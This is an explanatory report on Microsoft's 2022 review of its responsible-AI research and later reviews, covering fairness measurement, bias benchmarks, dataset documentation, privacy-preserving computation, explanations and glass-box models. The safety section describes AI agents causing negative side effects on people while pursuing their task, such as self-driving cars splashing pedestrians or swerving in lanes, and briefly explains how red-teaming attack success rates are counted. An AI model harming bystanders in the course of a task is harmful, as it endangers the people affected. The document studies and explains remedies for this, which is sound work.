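# Microsoft's 2022 review of its responsible AI research, and what followed

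## What the 2022 review said and who wrote it

Responsible AI is Microsoft's name for its work to make AI systems fair, reliable, safe, private, inclusive, transparent and accountable. *Advancing AI trustworthiness* ("the 2022 review"), a long post published on the Microsoft Research blog on 1 February 2022, summarizes the research side of that work. It lists 42 different papers under six themes, for a total of 43 entries because one paper appears under two themes.

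The byline lists Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Kathy Walker. *Advancing transparency*, a 2024 successor from Microsoft, lists Vorvoreanu as director of user-experience research and education at Aether, and Walker as working at Allovus Design. Aether is the internal committee that advises Microsoft's leadership on AI ethics, and an editor's note credits it with compiling the 2022 review. According to the note, the review is only a "sampling", and every paper in it had an Aether participant among its authors, often alongside people from universities and other companies. Aether was therefore choosing among its own participants' papers, which is normal for a year in review but does not make a neutral survey of the field. The post doesn't state how Aether selected them.

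Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016, and Horvitz has chaired it. The name stands for AI and ethics in engineering and research. According to *Aether Committee*, an undated page on Horvitz's website, one of its working groups proposed the criteria for the Sensitive Uses review in 2017. This review checks AI uses that could injure people, affect their legal status or life opportunities, or restrict their human rights. At first, Aether ran these reviews itself as well as advising, and some led Microsoft to turn down or limit work for particular customers.

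Aether, the committee behind the review, helped set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. The new office took over the Sensitive Uses reviews and, with Aether's experts, wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for product teams. By February 2022, Aether was no longer in charge of the company's rules, but it still studied new problems and made recommendations.

### Planning for failure

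In the 2022 review, Vorvoreanu and Walker start from the concern that people expect too much of computers and may come to believe they cannot be wrong. AI systems rely on statistical methods and can err at any point in their life cycle, so the two write that failures will eventually happen. Builders should therefore plan for failures, work out what kind they are, and limit the harm. The aim is "appropriate trust", which they define from the builder's side as reliable models plus communication that sets proper expectations.

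Researchers can instead define appropriate trust in a way they can test, as a user relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a system is right nine times in ten and its user accepts every answer. The builder has made a fairly reliable model and may have published its error rate, but the user still accepts every mistake. Researchers call this overreliance. Higher accuracy makes the mistakes rarer without making the user any better at catching them.

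Measurement is the first of the six themes. Models that score or classify people help shape the society they describe, so Vorvoreanu and Walker want builders to justify how they turn an abstract quality such as socioeconomic status into numbers, to check how well a system works for different groups, and sometimes not to build it at all. On human-AI collaboration, some papers train models to help where people are weakest, and others study updates that make what users have learned about a system unreliable. For example, an update might make a skin-cancer model more accurate overall but less accurate on facial moles, and a physician might not notice. The section on language technology draws on a critical survey of 146 papers about bias and introduces a playbook for planning for a language system's errors.

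Transparency, the fourth theme, covers dataset documentation and experiments that test whether people can use what a model shows them. The section on interpretability algorithms is mostly about glass-box models, whose full calculation a person can read and edit. Safety, security and privacy come last and are presented as open questions.

The review makes two especially confident claims. Microsoft says it has developed glass-box methods that are "now as accurate as previous black-box methods" and yield fully interpretable, editable models, but the post gives no dataset, task or margin for this. It also says that forcing a new version of a model to stay compatible with the old one reduces accuracy, and that personalising the training objective can improve this trade-off by as much as 300 percent for specific users. That figure is a best case, so it doesn't show how much a typical user gains,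 and a better trade-off doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate model.

The review is frank for a corporate blog in admitting gaps. A large study found that explanations may not significantly improve how well a person and an AI system perform together. Datasets that many researchers trusted to measure stereotyping can themselves cause stereotyping harm. People who used a supposedly interpretable model to predict New York apartment prices had trouble noticing when it was plainly wrong.

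That last result is hard to reconcile with the glass-box claim. Vorvoreanu and Walker write that only research with users can establish what is interpretable, but a few paragraphs later they call a whole family of models fully interpretable without mentioning a user study.

### Side effects of incomplete knowledge

The safety discussion relies on one overview article, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020). Its third author, Ece Kamar, co-chaired Aether's working group on reliability and safety. The article defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects when the agent operates in the open world.

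The cause is an incomplete model. A self-driving car that minimises travel time will drive fast through puddles because its model doesn't treat splashing pedestrians as bad. The plan is optimal given what the designers included. The other driving example in the 2022 review is a car that swerves left and right to locate itself in its lane. Saisubramanian and colleagues take this example from a 2018 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and add that the car rarely prompted the driver to take control.

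This can happen even when the designers' goal is right. In Boston, cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. Passengers want a car that avoids obstacles, but the system lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles the birds, which its developers later added. Testing also misses dangers. The risk of a robot vacuum cleaner catching the hair of someone lying on the floor emerged only after the product reached Asia.

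Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties, which help to decide what kind of remedy can work.

| Property | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Missing a construction worker's hand signals is critical; splashing is significant but would hardly justify a recall |
| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
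| Avoidability | Avoidable or not | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that pushes a box over rugs dirties them often if rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A robot scratches the wall in 20% of its slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot detects the scratch but has no information that scratches are bad |
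| Exclusivity | Blocks the task or not | Most research concerns side effects that leave the task unharmed, which are harder to foresee |

Several remedies penalize side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein had themselves developed one that gives the agent's task priority over avoiding side effects. Let V* be the highest expected reward the agent can earn on its task, and let δ be the loss the user will tolerate, which they call slack. Among all plans π with V(π) ≥ V* − δ, the agent picks the one with the smallest expected penalty for side effects. It learns the penalties from feedback. With two minutes of slack, for example, a car could slow down for puddles as long as the trip took at most two minutes longer than the fastest one. Because the task has priority, the method does not suit side effects that endanger people, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge.

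Other researchers forbid the agent to change any feature of its surroundings if it is unsure whether the user would mind. If no plan works under those limits, the agent asks a person what it may change. A later version stops altogether when the harm is unavoidable. Other methods penalise any departure from a baseline, such as the starting state or the result of doing nothing. These depend heavily on the choice of baseline and can penalise changes that nobody minds. A person can also rearrange the environment so that the agent does less damage, if the person is present and the environment allows it.

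The evidence for all this was thin. Eight of the ten methods that Saisubramanian and colleagues compare handle only side effects that follow an action every time, which rules out the scratched wall. Researchers were testing the methods on toy problems, often simple grid worlds. Saisubramanian's team set up a public repository of real incidents partly to move the field past that stage. The team also left open what to do when several agents cause harm together, or when the harm comes slowly, as it might with a recommender system. Vorvoreanu and Walker repeat the advice that users need ways to avoid or reduce side effects, and the admission that nobody can train a system for all the unknowns of the real world, but they do not mention the toy problems.

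### Computing on private data

Removing names from a dataset does not always protect the people in it, because an attacker may still be able to identify them. The 2022 review points to three techniques that allow useful computation while exposing less data. One is homomorphic encryption, in which a client sends a server the encrypted input C(x), the server computes C(f(x)) without decrypting anything, and only the client can read the result f(x). Another is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. In the classic puzzle, two millionaires learn which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes.

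Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, usually by adding noise. A randomised function f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent of its former value.

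The mathematics of privacy-preserving computation works, but getting people to use it is harder. On that problem, the review relies on an interview study, *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation* (Agrawal, Binns and colleagues, 2021). The researchers spoke to nine people in spring and summer 2020, for 55 minutes on average. Vorvoreanu and Walker describe the interviewees as builders of AI systems, policymakers and industry leaders. More exactly, they were three cryptography researchers, two policy specialists, three people from industry and a designer, all of whom had worked on projects related to privacy-preserving computation.

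Most were confident that the techniques would prove practical, and one policy specialist thought they could already be deployed commercially. People trying to apply them were less optimistic. A data scientist at a large accounting firm could not see how to use the academic methods on time series. One cryptographer called the tools "brittle", since a small change in settings can ruin speed, security or privacy. A developer using RSA, an older encryption method, mostly chooses a key length, while one using homomorphic encryption has to make many choices that affect one another. Software libraries could hide this complexity, but then developers could not use the tricks that make the computation fast enough. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that specialists build components for common tasks and ordinary developers plug them in.

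Vorvoreanu and Walker report the confidence and the gap between theory and practice, and call for help from researchers in human-computer interaction, but they leave out the concerns about power raised in the study. One interviewee asked what "state of the art cryptography" would mean to a citizen facing facial recognition at a border. Agrawal and colleagues warn that experts could impose such systems on people who never agreed to them, and that the word "privacy" was coming to include corporate and government secrecy. A sample of nine specialists is too small to show how common any of these views were, and people who build a technology may well be optimistic about it. Their complaints about usability are more credible because they had less reason to exaggerate them.

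Vorvoreanu and Walker write much less about security. They ask how to stay ahead of attackers who want to subvert an AI system or steal from it, but discuss no papers on the subject. The five papers listed under "privacy and security" appear from their titles to be about protecting data during computation.

### Omissions and later reviews

The 2022 review gives no example of the research changing a Microsoft product. It links to toolkits for developers but gives no figures on who used them or what effect they had. It does not mention the Office of Responsible AI, the Responsible AI Standard, or OpenAI, the AI laboratory that Microsoft had backed since 2019. It has a section on language technology but does not discuss large generative models. The post ends by urging each reader to pause and ask "what could go wrong, and what can *I* do to prevent it?" It does not say who decides if a developer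 raises a concern and their manager wants to ship anyway.

Microsoft's *Research Collection*, a similar post published on 13 April 2020, covered fairness, transparency, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and private AI, with contributions from five named researchers. Much of it introduced software that outsiders could download, such as Fairlearn for assessing fairness and InterpretML for understanding models. The 2022 review gives more space to research that found problems with a favoured method.

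Vorvoreanu and Walker also wrote the next two reviews. In the one Microsoft published on 12 January 2023, they repeatedly used the word "reflexivity", meaning that developers should examine their own assumptions about whom they are building for. They now wrote openly about commercial pressure, describing practitioners who struggled to assess fairness while their companies pushed products into new markets. For the first time in the series, the review had a separate section on tools for foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different applications. Vorvoreanu and Walker also returned to side effects, describing experiments in which systems learned from human feedback to avoid them, though collecting accurate feedback remained a problem.

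A year later, Microsoft's *Advancing transparency*, dated 10 January 2024, focused mainly on generative AI. It opens with the surge in generative models and discusses OpenAI's GPT-4, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the risk that explanations increase overreliance. Its coverage of privacy now includes a demonstration that an attacker can extract private information from a language model that completes emails. Its examples include chatbots and coding assistants, whereas the 2022 review used mole classifiers and apartment prices.

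The 2024 review appears to be the last in the series surveying Aether's papers. Since then, Microsoft (2025) has issued a general year in review for its research division, on 19 December 2025, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* introduces the third annual transparency report on the company's programme.

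## How the research measured unfairness

Nobody can directly observe a person's socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a language model's tendency to stereotype. Social scientists call such abstract qualities constructs and measure them through observable stand-ins. Jacobs and Wallach argued in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness arise because the stand-in doesn't match the construct. They wanted computer scientists to adopt measurement modelling, the social sciences' method for stating how a stand-in relates to its construct and testing whether it does.

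### Income as a measure of status

To measure socioeconomic status, for example, a developer first names the construct, a person's social and economic position relative to others, and then chooses something observable, such as income. The developer then sets out the assumptions that link the two. Let s be the person's true status, i their true income and î the income on record. In the simplest model, s = i and î = i, so s = î. The developer is then assuming that status is the same thing as income and that the records are perfect.

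The assumption s = i fails for an artist with large savings and a small income. A scholarship fund that ranked applicants by income would favor the artist over a nurse with a modest wage and no savings.

The assumption î = i failed in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system added up the wages paid into a claimant's account in a rolling one-month window. If £1,000 arrived on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both could fall in the same window. The system then treated £2,000 as the monthly wage and cut the next benefit payment. Human Rights Watch exposed the error, which especially hurt people with irregular pay dates.

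The last step is to test the measure. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result when the construct hasn't changed. Universal Credit's developers could have moved the start of the window by a few days and checked whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same. A model for rating teachers in New York gave Tim Clifford, who had taught for 26 years, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

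Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and argue that none can be settled with a simple yes or no.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly: a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct? | No: it omits wealth, education and occupation |
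| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures? | Partly: fuller measures include income among other things |
| Discriminant | Does it capture some other construct by accident? | A perfect correlation with gender, or none with race, would be a warning |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things it leaves out? | Somewhat, at least for very high and very low incomes |
| Hypothesis | Does it support accepted findings? | Mostly: low status goes with poor health, though wealthy students with low incomes are an exception |
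| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Universal Credit claimants lost money they were owed |

A model can pass the usual tests of machine learning and still fail tests of fairness. Some American health systems use models to pick patients for extra care, and many of these models treat the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Black patients often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their care cost less. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 percent of the patients one such model selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this, because cost was a poor measure of need.

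Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness itself as a contested construct. Their main case is COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 70 percent of the reoffenders, and 70 percent of the people it flags reoffend. It then wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in group A who do not reoffend (30 percent), but only 60 of the 800 in group B (7.5 percent). Arithmetic cannot settle which kind of equality matters more, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about that openly, as a choice of values. Both sides' figures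 also rely on another doubtful stand-in, since COMPAS uses arrests to measure crime.

### Bias papers and bias benchmarks

Researchers on language technology had often failed to name the construct they were measuring. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process written text, all they could find up to May 2020. About 16 percent gave a vague motive or none, and 32 percent had no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on the system's performance instead. Thirty papers cited unfair allocation of things such as jobs or credit, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it.

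Papers also used "bias" for different problems. Some used "racial bias" to describe software that associates African American names with unpleasant words, and others used it to describe toxicity filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns how a system represents people and the second how it treats what they write, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

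Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations. Researchers should draw on work outside computing about language and social hierarchy, and treat demeaning portrayals as harmful in themselves, without having to show that anyone lost a job because of them. They should state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. And they should work with the communities affected and question who holds power over the technology.

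A year later, an overlapping team at Microsoft Research applied the same concern to test sets. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) audited four benchmarks that consist of paired sentences. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, which an ideal model should do half the time. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a system links "he" or "she" to the right person when the sentence mentions an occupation.

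Four of the auditors examined items independently, merged their notes into a list of faults, and labelled random samples of 100 items, or all 120 templates for Winogender. An in-house editor later counted each fault in the same samples.

| Benchmark | Items free of faults (auditors) | Commonest faults (editor's count per sample) |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 6% | Groups or traits that don't compare, 39; unnatural text, 35 |
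| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | Mismatched topics, 49; unnatural text, 34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | Pair doesn't contrast a stereotype with anything, 33; unnatural text, 30 |
| WinoBias | 22% or 38%, by type of item | Unnatural text, 28; grammar, 12 |
| Winogender | 58% | Stereotype harmless or irrelevant, 4; grammar, 2 |

The title of "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" comes from a StereoSet item meant to test for racial stereotypes. The item opens with the speaker saying they like Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelled. The model must then choose between a continuation about an exchange student who starred in art shows and one about an exchange student who starred on the football team. Neither continuation follows from the statement about salmon, and Norwegian is a nationality rather than a race, so it is unclear what a model's choice would reveal about racism.

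The audit has its own reliability problem, because its verdict on Winogender depends on who is judging. The auditors judged about four in ten of the 120 templates faulty, while the editor recorded only seven faults across all of them. The auditors describe the editor's counts as likely lower bounds, but the gap is large. The case against StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs is much stronger, since the editor found the most common fault alone in about a third or more of each sample.

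The auditors argued that a 50 percent target could encourage developers to build models that stereotype half the time, and that some of the "anti-stereotypes" are themselves offensive. They did not observe any model becoming more harmful, so Microsoft went a little too far in its 2022 review when it concluded from this audit that such datasets can themselves cause harm.

### Separate results for separate groups

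Even a valid measure can hide unfairness when averaged across groups. Suppose a speech recogniser fails for 5 percent of 900 speakers and for 30 percent of another 100. That is 75 failures among 1,000 speakers, or 7.5 percent, which matches neither group's rate. Suppose an update then cuts the larger group's failure rate to 4 percent but raises the smaller group's to 35. The overall rate improves to 7.1 percent, although the recogniser now works less well for the smaller group, which it already served worse.

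Disaggregated evaluation reports each group's result separately. The idea is simple but involves many decisions, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out for developers and outside testers. Researchers at Stanford had already found that speech recognisers from five companies, including Microsoft, made far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones.

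Choosing the groups is difficult because race and gender are social categories. Asking people how they identify is usually better than guessing from their appearance, but testers often can't ask. They can sort faces by skin tone instead, though that limits what they can conclude about race. Testing for differences by race or gender separately can also hide failures. In the Gender Shades study, three commercial gender classifiers had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women or darker-skinned people overall.

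Choosing test data involves compromises. An existing dataset is cheap but may include few people from the group being studied. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4 percent of one standard face dataset and 4.4 percent of another. Gender Shades therefore used portraits from the websites of six parliaments. This balanced its dataset, but the people pictured had not consented. A system's own records reflect real use but often lack information about group membership. New recordings from paid volunteers give testers the most control, but they cost the most and place the burden of taking part on people who are already disadvantaged. Some people with disabilities could not record and upload the samples that would have helped.

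Small samples make measured failure rates less certain. With 30 failures among 100 speakers, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from roughly 21 to 39 percent. With 3 failures among 10, it runs from about 7 to 65 percent, which is too wide to be of much use. Barocas and colleagues recommend methods that report this uncertainty and suggest concentrating on a few important groups when data are scarce. Statistical models can share information across groups, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold.

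A gap between groups may also have another cause. The US standards agency NIST found that face recognition missed more matches for Asian people, but noted that the time between the paired photographs might explain it. Testers could hold such factors constant, but this might hide a real problem. For example, testing only in good light would conceal that poor light hurts face detection more for people with darker skin. Barocas and colleagues conclude that most well-known evaluations of this kind are exploratory and can't establish what causes a gap. They also concede that if the "correct" answers are themselves biased, as with the care costs, separate results for each group will be meaningless.

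### Documenting datasets

Many of these problems are easier to spot if someone has recorded where the data came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, uses, distribution and upkeep, including who paid for the data, whether the people in it consented, and which tasks it should not be used for.

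The researchers refined the datasheet questions for about a year and tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. Those teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited a yes or no answer. They did not want software to fill in the answers, because the main purpose was to make dataset creators think, ideally before they collected any data. A datasheet may expose a dataset's lack of validity, but it does not prove that the dataset is valid.

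Microsoft, Google and IBM began documentation pilots, but these did not make the practice routine. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, a 2022 study by Heger, Marquis, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, examined how practitioners documented data. In its January 2023 review, Microsoft summarised the study as finding that their practices were "informal and inconsistent". Practitioners needed documentation that fitted into their existing work and made clear why a question mattered for responsible AI.

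Aether's transparency working group responded with a revised template, which Microsoft (2022) describes as the original datasheet edited for practitioners in industry. The group tells teams to assign each question to someone, because often no one person knows all the answers, and suggests a separate version for each release of a dataset that is still in use. *Open Datasheets* (Cintron Roman, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more convenient form that requires no programming and produces machine-readable documentation, which makes datasets easier to find and compare. But people may fill in the fields without the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted to encourage.

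### Generative AI and the same old faults

Generative models made measurement harder because they can produce almost anything and nobody can read it all. In the 2024 review, Microsoft describes a framework in which one language model plays the user and another checks the replies for harm. Its validity depends on the definitions, conversation templates and marking guidelines that human experts write. Microsoft also presents FairPrism, a set of 5,000 English texts labelled for harms related to gender and sexuality. The labels are detailed because a broad one such as "toxic" doesn't show who is at risk or how.

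Microsoft Research's Sociotechnical Alignment Center has continued this work. In a 2025 position paper, Wallach and colleagues argued that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face. They distinguish the loose concept people have in mind, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting numbers. Two teams that disagree about whether a chatbot is "toxic" may have different definitions, in which case a bigger test set won't settle the disagreement.

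Related work found similar trouble in red teaming, where testers report the share of attacks that succeed. These rates are comparable only if the testers count in the same way. An attack that works once in 100 attempts has about a 40 percent chance of working at least once in 50, so a team that counts an attack as successful if any of 50 attempts works will report a far higher rate than one that counts each attempt separately. When an AI system judges other systems' answers, developers usually check its judgments against human ratings, but if a question has several defensible answers, forcing each person to pick one can make a good judge look bad.

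Wallach co-wrote every paper from *Measurement and Fairness* to the documentation study, except *Open Datasheets*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) provides an outside check on another benchmark, RedditBias, which is built from Reddit comments. The survey found that the data lean heavily towards groups that are frequent targets of online abuse, which is reasonable for a stress test but misleading as a picture of the population. It also found no race-related links in the data, and advises against using RedditBias to assess racial fairness unless someone expands its word list and collects the comments again. The survey checked for bias in the labels using scores from a small GPT-2 model as a proxy, which also needs validating. RedditBias dates from 2021, so this is evidence that old faults remain in benchmarks people can still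 use, but weaker evidence about newer ones.

Product teams under the commercial pressure that Microsoft described in its 2023 review may not have time for these methods, and some can't tell which groups their systems will affect. Jacobs and Wallach concede that testing validity can be time-consuming, but reply that skipping it risks creating a world nobody wants. Gebru and colleagues concede that datasheets always take time and may expose a company to legal risk, but expect them to save some time on one-off questions and to be well worth it overall.

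Neither reply includes figures for the hours spent or the harm avoided, so a manager with a deadline could fairly call them unsupported assertions. The individual cases are more persuasive. Shifting Universal Credit's one-month window would have taken much less work than correcting claimants' benefits afterwards, and anyone who read the salmon item could have rejected it in a minute. However, recruiting and recording hundreds of speakers from a small group is expensive, and if a team delays it until after release, those speakers have to discover the errors themselves.

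## Whether explanations and readable models help people

Even an accurate and fair model can lead to poor decisions if the person using it accepts its mistakes or ignores its good advice. Researchers therefore look for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. If a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, a model 85 percent, and the two together 83 percent, the model has helped the doctor, but the pair is still less accurate than the model alone.

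### Training a model to work with people

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself and only afterwards work out which cases it should pass to a person. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained both parts together. For each case x, their system either answers alone or pays a cost c to get a person's answer, h. Let m(x) be the model's own prediction, y the correct answer, and q(x) a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the system leans towards asking. In the simpler of their two methods, training minimises

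ℓ(y, q(x)·h + (1 − q(x))·m(x)) + c·q(x),

where ℓ is a penalty for being wrong. When q(x) is close to 1, the model's own prediction hardly affects the penalty. Training therefore concentrates on the cases that the model will have to handle alone.

The team tested this on recorded answers from volunteers who classify galaxies and from pathologists who looked for breast cancer in lymph node slides under time pressure. With their other method, which estimates how much a person's answer would help before asking for it, joint training cut the combined penalty for errors and questions on the galaxies by up to 73 percent for the simplest model and up to 14 percent for a deeper one. On the cancer slides, deeper models typically gained 2 percent or less, because a model that can already learn most of the task benefits less from specialising.

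The cancer result shows how joint training can make a model specialise. More than two thirds of the pathologists' errors fell in a tenth of the slides. On those slides, joint training reduced the model's error rate from 29 percent to zero, but the model made more errors where the pathologists were almost perfect. That group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, though. Recorded answers also can't show how pathologists would behave if a machine sent them only the cases that were difficult for it.

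Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, let a person choose between accepting the model's recommendation and solving the problem without it. A right decision adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving the problem subtracts λ for the effort. If the person would be right with probability a, accepting gives at least as high an expected score whenever the model's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a person who never errs, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75 percent. The person ignores recommendations below the threshold, so a developer can give up accuracy there to gain some above it.

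In the 2022 review, Microsoft cites experiments on real-world datasets as evidence that such retraining can improve the team's performance. Retraining did mostly improve expected utility, but that score can rise when the model becomes more confident in a correct answer, even if nobody's decision changes. The researchers also calculated the payoff from the decisions themselves. Retraining lowered it in all eight comparisons, which covered four real datasets on credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, each with two types of model. On the hospital data it fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The experiments used simulated people who always followed the threshold rule.

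On one of the credit datasets, retraining produced a model that was never confident enough for the person to accept its advice. This was an improvement, because the original model, though 73 percent accurate, gave the team a slightly lower expected utility than the person would have had alone.

### Explanations that persuade

Designers hope explanations will help people tell good AI advice from bad. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people, so they could improve simply by agreeing with it more often. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI alone 87 percent, and the two together 75 percent.

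In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested AI explanations on examples chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. One version explained only the recommended answer, another explained the two most likely answers, and a third added the second most likely answer only when the AI was unsure.

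On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 percent, which is complementary performance. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Given the spread of the beer scores, the benefit of explanations could be about one percentage point at most, so the experiment was large enough to detect a large benefit.

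The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so it increased overreliance. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve the results on the reviews, so better software might not have solved the problem. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were so obvious that people had learned to doubt it.

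### The apartment with three bathrooms

Another approach is to show people the whole model instead of giving them an argument for each answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Some could see their model's formula, others saw only its predictions, and a fifth had no model. The models used either two or eight features of an apartment. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between these groups would come from how the model was presented.

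People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box did. Everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions they were given.

The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not, which is the opposite of what a readable model is meant to achieve. The gap was modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a repeat with 750 people and lower prices. Both figures are converted from the test statistics.

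In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, except among people who saw a message warning them about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with participants so focused on the formula that they overlooked what was unusual about the apartment.

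The participants were members of the public using a single linear model, and doctors or data scientists might do better. The researchers had found the weakness by reading the formula, which would have been harder with a black box. A readable model can therefore help someone who has time to look for faults before anyone uses it, even if it distracts people making one decision after another.

### Updates that undo what users have learned

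Even a user who has learned when to trust a model may have to relearn this after an update. The 2022 review gives an example from skin-cancer diagnosis, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 68 of 80 body moles and 18 of 20 facial moles. After an update, it correctly diagnoses 78 of the body moles and 12 of the facial moles. Overall accuracy rises from 86 to 90 percent, but accuracy on facial moles falls from 90 to 60 percent. A doctor who specialises in faces and still trusts the model will now accept four wrong diagnoses in ten.

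Developers can measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right. If the mole update causes no new errors on bodies, and the old model was also right about the 12 facial moles the update gets right, its compatibility is 80 out of 86, or 93 percent. This figure, too, hides the problem with faces. Developers can also penalise new mistakes during training, though this reduces accuracy, as the 2022 review mentions.

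*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gave extra weight to the cases that a particular user tends to see. The researchers varied the penalty, plotted accuracy against compatibility, and compared the area under the curve with that of an update that ignored individual users. In an experiment on ten students, the area was just over 300 percent larger for one student, which appears to be the source of the "300 percent" in the 2022 review. The average gain was around 20 percent, and the area was slightly smaller for three students. The model predicted whether the students would answer questions correctly, so the experiment did not involve doctors, or anyone deciding whether to take a model's advice.

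Updating a model can also invalidate advice given to people outside the team. A lender may tell a refused applicant what to change to qualify for a loan, then retrain its model and refuse the applicant again even after they make the change. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained models on a German credit dataset and then on a corrected version of it. Between 0 and 100 percent of the advice stopped working, depending on the model and the method of giving advice. Advice that asks for the smallest possible change is especially likely to fail, because it leaves the applicant just above the approval threshold. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method for finding advice that is more likely to remain valid after an update.

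### Reading and editing a generalized additive model

Most of Microsoft's work on glass-box models uses the generalized additive model, or GAM. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve for one feature, such as age. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where contributions can simply add up. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital, g is usually the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the starting value is −3, a patient's age adds 1.2 and a low oxygen level adds 0.8. The total is −1, which corresponds to a 27 percent risk. A doctor can look up each contribution on a graph and do the sum by hand.

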